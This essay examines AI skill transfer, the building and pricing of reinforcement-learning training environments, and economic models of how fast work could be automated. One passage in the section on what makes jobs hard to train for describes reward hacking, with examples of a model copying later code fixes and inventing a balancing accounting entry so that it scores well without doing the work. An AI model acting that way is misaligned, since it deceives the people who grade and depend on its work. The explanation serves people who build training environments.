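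Training in the grid world cut the model's success at shopping from 29% to 10%. Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to rely on the list of available actions that the grid world gives at every step, which the shop does not provide. Someone who learned bookkeeping on software with drop-down menus might also hesitate at a blank form, but she would hardly do worse than a person with no training.

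Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, found that training a model in one setting usually made it worse in others. They trained a Llama model in one of four settings, from two different starting points, and tested it in the others. It did worse than before the training in 16 of the 18 comparisons. For example, training on shopping reduced its success at household tasks from 26% to 11%.

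Adding irrelevant details to the training tasks, such as the colour of a wall, reduced the damage by forcing the model to pick out what mattered. Even then, the model still performed below its starting level in 14 of 15 comparisons. Training in a realistic household harmed other abilities more than training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. A company that builds simulated offices to train AI therefore can't assume that the most lifelike one will teach the most general skills.

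Transfer is much stronger when the activity stays the same and only the material changes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an action. Training it on text commands in a terminal raised its score there by 14.2 points. Its predictions also improved by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web searches and 5.0 for calls to external tools. On average, these untrained areas gained about two-thirds as much as the trained one, compared with a twelfth in Xi and colleagues' experiment. But the gains in the untrained areas appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have been learning what kind of answer to give.

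### Training on many kinds of task

The agent experiments used small models and mostly trained them in one setting at a time. Leading developers train much larger models on many kinds of task at once, which could have a different effect. A model trained only in the grid world can succeed by relying on the list of actions available there. If it also has to shop, search and write code, relying on that list fails so often that training removes the habit and favours methods that work across all the tasks.

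*Agent-World* (2026) tests this by increasing the number of training environments from zero to about 2,000. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Much of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments, and further additions helped less. About half of the average gain came from a web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

The variety of training tasks can matter more than their number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a model trained on 25,000 real programming problems with one trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds. The second model did better at mathematics, which neither had trained on. Cheng and colleagues also found that a copy trained on all six subjects usually did at least as well in each subject as a copy trained on that subject alone.

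These results support a modest version of the hope that training on 300 tasks could cover thousands. Patel described the choice to Sutskever as either adding ever more environments or finding a method that learns something general from one. Adding environments clearly works to some extent. But all four tests in *Agent-World* involve using software tools, so they don't show whether the same training would make a model better at drafting a contract or planning a school timetable.

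### A rising tide across office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, provides evidence on a much wider range of work. It examines whether AI progress arrives as "crashing waves", where models suddenly master a narrow set of tasks, or as a "rising tide", where they gradually improve at most tasks.

The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They wrote realistic examples for 6,648 of these tasks and gave them to a selection of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes, though an answer rated 7 met only the minimum requirements.

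On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by similar amounts for short and long tasks, and in most groups of occupations. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the chance of success by only about seven percentage points. Averaged over all the models, success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the survey covered only tasks that involve text. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues, but they regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

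The survey measures the range of tasks at which models are competent, not how well they learn. Each prompt had to contain everything the model needed, so the model never had to find out how a particular company does things, which takes up much of a new employee's first month. Answers were also limited to 700 words, and the models couldn't open files or ask a colleague.

### Transfer or broader training data

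Transfer would produce a rising tide, and so could training on a wider range of tasks. If developers trained their models mainly on mathematics and programming, and the models then became better at writing care plans and sales reports, the improvement must have carried over from other tasks. But developers may also have added care plans and sales reports to the training data, or hired nurses and sales managers to write and grade examples. The survey results would look the same in both cases. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, outside researchers can't tell which happened without knowing what the models trained on.

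A developer could separate the two with an experiment on three copies of one pretrained model. All three would receive brief training in how to answer questions, so that learning the right format couldn't pass for transfer. The first copy would stop there. The second would train on the developer's full range of tasks. The third would train on everything except, say, legal work, with extra examples from other fields to keep the total amount of training equal. Experienced lawyers would then grade all three on legal tasks without knowing which copy wrote which answer. The share of the improvement due to transfer would be

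share = (score without legal training − starting score) / (score with full training − starting score)

If the three copies scored 50%, 70% and 62%, the share would be 12 / 20, or 60%. Legal training would account for the remaining 40%, and a developer might reasonably expect decent results in fields the model had never trained on. If the third copy scored 51%, the share would be 5%, and nearly all the improvement would depend on legal examples.

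The developer would also have to remove tasks closely related to legal work, such as contract reviews filed under management. It would have to repeat the experiment with other occupations too, since Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the share would vary widely between fields.

All three copies would have read an enormous amount of law in pretraining, so the experiment would show only whether later training on other work helps a model use legal knowledge it already has. To test whether that training helps a model learn new tasks, the lawyers could set problems in an invented legal system with its own courts, deadlines and rules of evidence. If the third copy handled these much better than the first, its training in other fields would have made it better at learning unfamiliar work.

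## Can developers train systems for each job instead?

A model doesn't need to transfer skills to new tasks if developers can train it on the work an employer wants done. Ajeya Cotra expected the first transformative AI systems to rely on such training. In a 2023 dialogue with colleagues, she predicted that an AI able to replace an engineer at OpenAI would get its coding instincts from training, much as a grizzly bear gets its instincts for catching salmon from evolution. A Stone Age baby raised today could learn to code, but Cotra doubted that the AI engineer, if it had a body, would learn to catch antelope nearly as fast, though nobody would need it to. She thought such systems could greatly speed up AI research while being much worse than people at learning new things, because they would be "trained on exactly what we wanted them to do for us".

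She also mentioned "Doing without transfer", an unpublished document by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. She called it good but didn't describe its contents.

The grizzly-bear argument is the most serious challenge to a strict bottleneck, because it accepts that machines may learn new tasks slowly but holds that they could still do the work. Cotra was talking about engineers, but the same reasoning applies to any job that someone can afford to train a model for. She wasn't confident that it would go smoothly. Systems less intelligent than people overall but more specialised might leave "a bunch of awkward gaps", so she found Ege Erdil's slower scenario plausible.

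Developers have since adopted this approach on a large scale. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and others, said that more than half of its training work now involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

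### How to train a model for a job

A developer that wants a model to process supplier invoices first needs a training environment, a simulated workplace where the model can practise. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the training-environment industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the actions a model can take plus everything that determines their effects. For invoices, this might be a copy of an accounting program, an inbox full of invented invoices and a file of company rules.

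The developer then writes exercises, each with a grader and an instruction such as "pay everything due by Friday". (The industry calls these exercises "tasks", which is easily confused with the tasks that make up a job.) The grader may be a program that compares the model's payments with the correct ones, or another model that marks the work against a checklist.

The model then attempts each exercise many times, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights towards the attempts that score above average. If it makes 64 attempts and pays the right invoices in two of them, it becomes more likely to do what it did in those two. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, no attempt scores above average and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted exercises that a model already gets right at least 2% or 3% of the time. Even at 2%, there is a 27% chance (0.98^64)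 that all 64 attempts fail. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the exercise with a harder one.

Finally, the developer tests the model on exercises it kept out of the training. A good result shows that the model can handle new invoices in the simulated company, but a real company may differ in ways that nobody anticipated. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that models generalise to some extent from this kind of training, but with "fundamental limitations".

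### What makes a job hard to train for

Some work takes too long to show results. Someone running a company may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right, whereas a person balancing a broom on her hand knows within a second whether a movement helped. In the 2023 dialogue, Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and add relatively few long ones. He guessed that 100 million tasks, or perhaps fewer, would be enough if each lasted a million seconds, or about twelve days. That many would still amount to about three million years of work.

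Training a system for long tasks takes so much practice that it has to happen in a simulation. The simulation must include how customers, rivals and regulators would react, and it is hard to know whether it gets this right. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by grading work at an early stage. For example, an experienced lawyer can grade a draft contract today, even though nobody will know for years whether it holds up in court.

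Other work is hard to grade at any speed. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of PowerPoint slides. A data company might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire management consultants and designers to write a checklist for good slides. The model then learns to satisfy the checklist, which is useful only insofar as the checklist matches what a client would want.

A model may also find a way to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment. In programming exercises, for example, a model may look up later versions of the same code, which already contain the fix. If the grader for the invoice exercises checked only that the accounts balance, the model could learn to invent an entry that balances them. Environment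 builders usually have to correct a grader many times before it is reliable.

Developers may not know enough about a job to simulate it. They can copy the look of an accounting program, but only the company using it knows which manager has to approve a late payment and why one supplier gets special terms. Some companies sell such information. ChinaTalk reports that data companies spend huge amounts on other firms' code, including records of bugs and how engineers fixed them. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises environments built with real business data. But a company whose methods give it an advantage has good reason not to sell information about them to a developer that also serves its competitors.

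### Which jobs suit the method

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to estimate how well this kind of training would work for every occupation in the United States. They started from O\*NET, the US occupational database, which lists 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations. They had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, decide whether each task requires a physical body. Tasks that do got a score of zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight questions:

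- How objectively can someone check the result?
- How cheaply can a computer simulate the setting?
- How much of the necessary information is available in digital form?
- How similar are the cases to one another, and how narrow is the expertise they require?
- How few decisions depend on earlier ones?
- How quick and detailed is the feedback?
- Can software do the task through commands, without having to click through screens?
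- Does the work result in something that a grader can judge by itself?

The RL Feasibility Index (RL stands for reinforcement learning) converts the average of the eight ratings to a scale from 0 to 100:

index = 100 × (average rating − 1) / 9

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Data entry clerks scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero because all their tasks are physical. Mid-level employees had the highest average score of any seniority level, 43, and executives had the lowest, 34, so executive jobs are among the harder ones to train systems for.

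Older measures of exposure to AI are mostly based on what language models can already help with. The best known, published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, is based on whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found a correlation of 0.91 between their index and the most widely cited version of that measure, but much of this comes from both rating physical work as having low exposure. Among digital tasks alone, the correlation was only 0.38, and with ratings by human judges it was slightly negative.

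Power plant operators and railway conductors, for example, score high on the new index and low on the old measure. They handle little text, but they can quickly see from their instruments whether an action worked. Musicians and chief executives score the other way round, because a language model can help with their writing but their success is hard to define or simulate. A high score doesn't mean that an employer would use the trained system, though, because a nuclear reactor is easier to simulate than a record label but mistakes there can do far more harm.

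Because the index is an average, high ratings on some questions can hide a very low rating on another. A task rated 1 for checking the result and 9 on everything else would score 78, higher than data entry, even though nobody could write a reliable grader for it. Such tasks are probably rare, since the ratings mostly rise and fall together. But mental health counsellors score slightly above the median occupation, even though the rating instructions cite psychotherapy outcomes as an extreme example of hard-to-judge work. They rank that high partly because so many other occupations are mostly physical.

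Two other language models produced almost the same ranking of occupations, but all three could share the same misconceptions about work. The instructions also allowed for methods that might become available within five years. Nobody has yet trained models on a sample of high- and low-scoring tasks to see whether the index predicts success, so it is better evidence of where developers might try this method than of where it will work. Consistent with the difficulties above, digital tasks received their lowest average ratings for how similar the cases are (4.4 out of 10) and how objectively someone can check the result (5.2).

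The 44% of tasks that need a body raise a different problem, a shortage of training data. Robots also learn from examples, but Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that the largest open collection of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours. Robots at work could collect more, but nobody would put them to work until they had been trained on a lot of data. The shortage doesn't affect the remote jobs that Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil were debating.

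### What it would cost to cover every task

Barber and Denain collected prices from people who build and buy environments. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Exercises usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

The computing power for training often costs more than the exercises. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected an attempt at a typical exercise to grow to about 500,000 tokens within a year. They multiplied this by 64 attempts and by $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. Using the exercise would then cost $480 in one training run, or $2,400 over five. The true cost is probably lower, because xAI's price includes a margin. Erdil, who was the most sceptical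 of the three debaters in 2023, now runs Mechanize with Barnett and Besiroglu. The company builds environments, the main substitute for the ability he thought machines lacked, so all three benefit if developers conclude that expensive exercises are worth buying.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to train a model for one O\*NET task. The number of exercises is a guess, based on Barber and Denain's observation that an environment may support hundreds:

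- Environment: $100,000
- Exercises: 500 × $1,000 = $500,000
- Computing power: 500 × $2,400 = $1.2 million
- Total: $1.8 million

It would cost about $18 billion to cover all 10,045 tasks that passed the physical test. The estimate ranges from $13 billion at the lowest usual prices for environments and exercises to $25 billion at the highest. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. A large developer could therefore cover the whole list within a few years if one version of each task were enough.

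One version won't always be enough, because employers do the same task in different ways. Suppose each additional version requires 50 new exercises and $20,000 of changes to the environment. At $3,400 per exercise, including computing power, each additional version would cost $190,000.

| Versions of each task | Cost per task | Cost for all 10,045 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.8 million | $18 billion |
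| 10 | $3.5 million | $35 billion |
| 100 | $21 million | $207 billion |
| 1,000 | $192 million | $1.9 trillion |
| 10,000 | $1.9 billion | $19 trillion |

The method is cheap if each task has ten versions but extremely expensive if each has ten thousand. With millions of employers, ten thousand is not an unreasonable number for tasks that every company does in its own way.

Nobody would pay for all these versions, though, because many would save less than they cost. The average occupation in O\*NET has about 20 tasks. If an employee costs $80,000 a year and divides her time equally, each task costs her employer $4,000 a year. To recover $1.8 million within two years, the first version would have to replace the work of 225 people on that task. An additional version would have to replace the work of 24. An insurer with hundreds of claims handlers would reach that number, but a firm with three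 accounts clerks would save $12,000 a year and need nearly 16 years to recover its money. The real headcounts and payback times would be higher, because this ignores the cost of running the model and correcting its mistakes.

Small firms may have cheaper options. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices training a customer's own version of o4-mini, a small model from 2025, at $100 per hour. A firm that already had an environment would spend $11,000 if it wrote 50 exercises at $200 each and trained for ten hours. It would recover that within two years if at least two employees did the task. Its staff would have to know how to write a good grader, and the model would be weaker than the best available.

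Instructions can cover many local differences without any training. The cost therefore depends on the number of versions that neither instructions nor transfer from similar work can cover, which nobody has measured. The estimate also assumes that each version stays useful, which won't be true for work that keeps changing.

### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that all this spending on separate skills shows that models lack something basic, since people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training skills into them beforehand, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not close.

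Patel described a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist whose work included judging from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that developers could easily train a model for. Patel thought both were right about the facts, but that the researcher had missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a separate training process for one laboratory's slides, then another for its next small task, whereas an employee can learn such things from a few comments.

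The table supports him on tasks like this one. If one biologist spends a twentieth of her time on it, even $11,000 may be hard to justify, and she probably has dozens of similar tasks. Patel went further, saying that nobody could automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills. That claim seems too strong for data entry or payroll, where many employers use the same software and the rules come from the tax authority.

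The choice he offers is also too stark. Airlines train pilots in simulators, even though pilots can learn on the job, because it is cheaper and safer for them to arrive with the skill. A developer whose models learned like people would still teach them to use a spreadsheet before selling them. So heavy spending on environments is weak evidence of whether developers expect a better method of learning soon, since they would want products to sell in the meantime even if they did. Cotra could also accept his conclusion about artificial general intelligence, since she expected transformative AI to arrive first.

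### Paying once for every copy

The usual reply to Patel is that a developer has to train a skill only once. A company that trains a payroll clerk gets one clerk and has to start again when she leaves, but a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has computers for. If 100,000 people do a task, $1.8 million of training comes to $18 per person, far less than an hour or two of a human trainer's time. On this view, it hardly matters that the model needed thousands of times as much practice as a person.

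Patel accepts much of this, and thinks it makes sense to build in skills with common tools such as web browsers. But he thinks people underestimate how much most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or situation. Copying a trained system spreads the cost of training a skill over everyone who uses it, which helps enormously with spreadsheets but hardly at all with one laboratory's slides.

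Neither side has measured how work divides between common and local skills. METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors suggests that local knowledge can matter a lot in software. But some of that knowledge fits in a set of notes, and a large employer can also copy a locally trained model. For example, a bank with 500 branches could train one model on its own procedures and use copies of it in every branch.

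Employers and developers are also looking for cheaper ways to capture local skills. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports that Meta has begun recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train AI agents, and that OpenAI expects the whole economy "to become a Reinforcement Learning Machine" that learns from recordings of professionals at work. If recordings could replace most of the hand-written exercises, a version for a single firm might cost much less than $190,000. But a recording doesn't show whether the employee did the right thing, so someone at the firm would still have to decide what counts as good work.

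## How fast would work be automated if machines learned new tasks slowly?

Recordings of people at work may be a cheaper source of training data than simulated offices, but someone has to do the work before it can be recorded. This delay is one of the limits on the speed of AI progress that Arvind Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra debated in Asterisk. Cotra said that learning inside real organisations would take time because developers have to wait for real customers to produce the data, and because people may not want a system tested on them while it is still making mistakes. Narayanan largely agreed with her summary.

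Narayanan added that the consequences of mistakes matter as well as the supply of data. A tool that writes research reports can be useful even if it makes some errors, because the reader can check a report before acting on it. A shopping agent's mistakes can waste the user's money. If companies keep AI away from work where mistakes are serious, it will get the least practice at that work.

The speed limit would hardly matter if training on games transferred strongly enough to real work. As an illustration, Cotra suggested that 10 million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples a system needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. A large law firm that finished 2,000 cases a year would need 5,000 years to produce 10 million examples, but only five years to produce 10,000. Fifty such firms could together produce 10,000 in about five weeks.

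Her figures were illustrative, and researchers have measured far weaker transfer between dissimilar tasks. Narayanan said the best evidence against his view would be a system that learned a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples of such skills were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

### Work that produces its own training data

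*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which machines learn from data that work produces. When a person processes an invoice, for example, the work leaves a record, and machines get better at processing invoices by learning from these records. Once a machine can do the task more cheaply than a person, companies switch to the machine, and its work then adds to the data too.

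Let D be the amount of data on a task, which is whatever existed at the start plus everything the economy has produced since. A machine's productivity at the task is

productivity = f × D^η

where f measures how useful data is for that particular task. The returns to data, η, lie between 0 and 1 and show how much machines gain from having more of it. Farboodi and colleagues set η to 0.2 in their simulations. At that value, doubling the data makes machines only 15% more productive, and they need 32 times as much data to become twice as productive. People are equally productive at every task and don't improve.

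The outcome also depends on σ, the substitutability of tasks, which measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the economy uses σ% more of it relative to the other. σ is low for safety inspections and architectural drawings, because a builder can't make up for a missing inspection with extra drawings. Companies can often answer customers by chat instead of by telephone, so σ is high for those two tasks.

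If data on one task is no help with any other, machines end up doing practically everything as long as

σ ≤ 1/η

With η at 0.2, this means any σ up to 5. The reason is easiest to see when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. As machines get better at the tasks with plenty of data, demand rises for the other tasks that go with them. People do those tasks, which produces the data machines need to take them over.

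If σ is above 1/η, and data is much more useful for some tasks than for others, automation can stall. Computing power goes to the tasks that machines already do well, those tasks produce still more data, and people permanently keep some of the other tasks. For example, a company that already has a good chatbot might move its customers to chat and never automate its telephone line. When automation stalls in this way, wages grow without limit, whereas under full automation they eventually stop growing.

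Nobody has measured σ or η for the whole economy. A σ above 5 seems unlikely, because it would mean that companies could very easily swap most kinds of work for one another. So if η is anywhere near 0.2, the model points towards full automation eventually. The remaining question is how long that would take.

### Why the last tasks take so long

Farboodi and colleagues first answer this for an economy with a fixed stock of machines and computing power. They find that people's share of tasks eventually falls as a power law, which means that each further halving takes longer than the one before. A simple case shows why. Suppose all tasks are alike, and let L be the amount of labour, K the stock of machines and t the time. Once machines do most of the work:

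- People's share of tasks is about L / (K × D^η).
- Each task's output, which is also the rate at which D grows, is about K × D^η.
- D therefore grows in proportion to t^(1/(1 − η)).
- People's share falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1 − η)).

The result depends heavily on η. Suppose people still do 10% of tasks ten years after the process begins, and the power law holds from then on:

| Returns to data (η) | Time until people do 5% of tasks | Time until people do 1% of tasks |
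|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 years | 100,000 years |
| 0.33 | 40 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 100 years |

Automation could still be fast at first. In one of the simulations, it advances at a roughly constant rate until machines do about 95% of tasks, and only then slows down. The simulation's units of time are arbitrary, so we can't use it to estimate how many years the fast phase would last. But an economy in which people do 5% of today's tasks would already be very different from ours.

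In this model, people keep the last tasks because computing power is scarce and earns more elsewhere, not because machines can't do them. When Farboodi and colleagues let companies build more machines, the slow finish disappears. More machines produce more output, which provides more data and pays for still more machines. In a simplified version where all tasks are alike, full automation arrives in finite time and output becomes infinite. Real output can't become infinite, because land and energy are limited, and they acknowledge that treating all tasks alike affects the result for automation. Still, both versions make the same assumption about how machines learn from data. The slow finish therefore comes from slow learning combined with a fixed stock of machines, and a fixed stock is realistic only when companies can't expand their computing power quickly.

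### What the model assumes about learning

Farboodi and colleagues assume that people do better when data is scarce and machines do better when it is plentiful. They describe this as an extreme version of the idea that people are more sample-efficient, so their results can't be evidence for it. They take the formula for productivity from research on language models, whose prediction errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. They then assume that productivity rises in proportion as errors fall (or to some power of that), which they call a "substantial" assumption. But a payroll system that makes half as many mistakes may be no more useful if the company still has to check every payslip.

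Some of their other assumptions make automation too easy. Data never goes out of date in the model, but in practice a change in tax law can make thousands of old invoices misleading. Every producer can also use everyone else's data for free, but real companies often keep theirs secret. Narayanan's speed limit would be stricter than the model's if each organisation had to collect its own examples.

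One assumption could instead make the model underestimate the speed of automation. In the model, better algorithms make machines cheaper for all tasks equally but don't reduce the amount of data a new task requires. An AI system that can work out an unfamiliar task in one sitting, as GPT-6 Astra did with the games in ARC-AGI-3, contradicts this assumption. If AI systems could also learn office tasks this way, the tasks with the least data would benefit most.

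### What spillovers change

In a fuller version of the model, data on one task also helps with others. A weight for each pair of tasks measures how useful data on one is for the other, and a machine's productivity depends on the weighted total of this data. Data on invoices might help with expense claims, data on expense claims with audits, and data on audits with fraud investigations. Farboodi and colleagues call the economy connected if a chain like this, with a limited number of links and a minimum strength, leads from every task to every other.

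In a connected economy, machines eventually do practically everything, whatever the values of σ and η. Some of what they learn from tasks with plenty of data keeps carrying over to tasks with less data, so those tasks can no longer lag behind permanently.

However, "eventually" could mean a very long time. If each link in a chain of tasks passes on a tenth of the data's value, three links pass on a thousandth, yet the tasks at either end still count as connected in the proof. Spillovers also don't change the long-run rate of automation when the stock of machines is fixed. In the simulations with hard-to-substitute tasks, stronger spillovers gave automation a one-time boost, but it then continued at the same slow pace.

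Farboodi and colleagues also assume that no weight in their model is negative, so learning one task can't make performance on another worse. This is more optimistic than the results of the experiments in which training a small model in one simulated setting usually made it worse in others. Broader training may come closer to the assumption.

Strong spillovers within one part of the economy can even delay automation of the rest. Suppose learning one programming task helps machines a great deal with other programming tasks but hardly at all with nursing or building management. Machines then become so productive at programming that companies earn more by using extra computing power there than elsewhere. If tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another, machines have to become much better at the other work before companies switch them to it. Software could therefore be almost fully automated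 while people still do almost everything else.

### When new tasks keep appearing

The main model has a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out the first premise of the argument for slow automation, that tasks with little data keep arising in the economy. Farboodi and colleagues discuss the case where new tasks keep appearing but prove nothing about it. They think the outcome depends on how fast new tasks appear compared with how strongly data on older tasks carries over to them.

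If new tasks appear quickly and machines can apply little of what they learned from old ones, people have a lasting role. They do each new task while data is scarce, and their work produces the data that later lets machines take over. By then, newer tasks have appeared. If new tasks appear slowly or closely resemble old ones, machines can do them almost at once, and people never get a useful head start.

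A rough calculation shows what this means for the amount of work left to people. Suppose machines already do all the older work, a fixed share of all work is new each year, and people do each new kind of work until machines have learned it. People's share of work is then

people's share = share of work that is new each year × years machines need to learn it

If 1% of work is new each year and machines take ten years to learn it, people do 10% of all work, compared with 1% if machines take one year. Slow learning therefore leaves people with a lot of work only if new work also appears quickly.

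### How quickly new kinds of work appear

The best historical evidence comes from job titles in the US census. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, built a database of new titles going back eight decades. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The race between automation and new work*, they found that slightly more than 60% of employment in 2018 was in job specialties introduced since 1940. They estimated this from lists of titles, without counting the workers in each. If 60 of the 100 titles in a broad occupation were new, they treated 60% of its workers as doing new work, although the new titles may have had fewer workers each than the old ones.

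Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used the same data to show how much new work appeared in each period. Titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of labour in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000. In 2018, titles added since 2000 accounted for 9.9%. If new work appeared evenly within each period, that comes to between 0.4% and 1.1% of all work a year. The table applies the calculation above to these rates:

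| Period | New work per year | People's share if machines need 2 years | If they need 10 years | If they need 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 0.4% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 2000–2018 | 0.6% | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| 1990s | 1.1% | 2% | 11% | 23% |

At these rates, people would keep only a small part of today's work unless machines took a decade or more to learn each new job. That small part would still be enough to stop AI from replacing 99% of remote jobs, the standard in the 2023 dialogue.

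These rates are uncertain. An earlier study by the economist Jeffrey Lin, which Esposito and Zhang cite, compared different editions of the job lists and found that new work fell from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000, but the newer data show it rising. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which drew on people's own descriptions of their occupations, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. That is about 0.4% for each year in between, close to the low end of the table.

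Job titles are also an imperfect measure of what machines would have to learn, because some new titles involve mostly familiar tasks. "Conference planner" was added to the lists in 1990, but people had long been booking rooms and sending invitations. A model might need little extra training for a job like that.

A job can change a great deal while its title stays the same. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) describes research on newspaper job advertisements from 1950 to 2000, when American work shifted from routine tasks towards analysis and dealing with people. A substantial part of this shift happened within existing job titles, so a count of new titles misses it. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied 14 million job advertisements from Chinese companies between 2018 and 2022. Some companies were already asking for skills that the standard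 occupational descriptions did not include until 2022. So even official lists of tasks, which are more detailed than job titles, can be years behind.

New companies also create unfamiliar work without adding job titles. From 1982 to 1998, companies hiring their first employees added an average of 2.78 million US jobs a year, roughly 3% of all payroll jobs, according to Esposito and Zhang. An accounts clerk at a new company has an old job title, but the company has its own customers, software and approval rules. If machines had to learn these afresh at each company, there would be several times more new work than the census suggests, though new companies would add very little new work if a page of instructions were enough.

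Automation may change the rate. Narayanan told Cotra that as AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, the definition of the job quickly shifts towards what AI can't yet do. He expects this to keep happening to the work of running a company, as it did when companies adopted the internet. If he is right, rates from before 2018 are too low for an economy that uses a lot of AI, although the new tasks would last only until AI could do them.

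People don't learn new work instantly either. The MIT Stone Center reports that workers in new jobs are younger and more educated than others, and earn more than similar workers in older jobs. The extra pay shrinks as more people learn the skills, which suggests that the skills are scarce at first and take time to learn. People's advantage therefore depends on how much sooner they learn a new job than machines do, rather than on how long machines take in total.

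### A person at every tenth step

New tasks can also appear within a single project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project as a series of decisions, most of which an AI system can handle. The rest are novel, meaning the system can't reliably predict what the person in charge wants, so the person has to tell it.

If one step in ten involves a novel decision, a project with 100 steps needs 10 interventions and one with 1,000 steps needs 100. A better system might need help with only one step in fifty, but a project ten times as long would still need ten times as much help. Liang calls this a novelty bottleneck and compares it to Amdahl's law in computing. Under that law, if a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, extra processors can make the program at most ten times as fast.

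The pattern changes if the system learns as it goes. Suppose the chance that it needs help at step t is 1/t, so that it always needs help with the first step, half the time with the second, and one time in a hundred with the hundredth. The expected number of interventions is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/E

for a project with E steps. That comes to about 5 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000. Slower learning helps too, as the middle column shows:

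| Steps in the project | A tenth of steps always need help | Need falls as 1/√t | Need falls as 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 19 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 62 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 199 | 10 |

A system that learns slowly can need more help at first than one that doesn't learn at all, but much less over a long project, so an employer who tried both for a week might choose the wrong one.

Liang also counts the effort of checking the system's work, correcting its mistakes and dividing the project into manageable parts. In most of Liang's simulations, checking a step takes a twentieth as much effort as giving an instruction, so checking a project of 1,000 steps would take as much effort as giving 50 instructions. Learning at the 1/t rate would reduce the effort of giving instructions from 100 to about 7.5, but the total including checking would fall only from 150 to about 58. To save more,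 the person would have to check less, which requires a system that makes fewer mistakes or finds its own mistakes.

Reliability could improve faster than Liang suggests. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of a mistake between checks below 20%, someone has to check about every 22 steps, or about every 223 steps if the system is 99.9% reliable. Liang thinks each extra nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly the same engineering effort, and concludes that the need for checks falls only slowly as systems improve. But by the paper's own formula, that effort would reduce the number of checks about tenfold each time.

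Liang acknowledges that the result comes largely from assuming that a constant share of decisions is novel and that the system learns nothing during a project. Liang calls the conclusion that human effort grows in step with the project "essentially bookkeeping". The random decisions in the simulations follow the same assumptions, so the simulations only confirm the arithmetic and provide no evidence about how often real systems need help.

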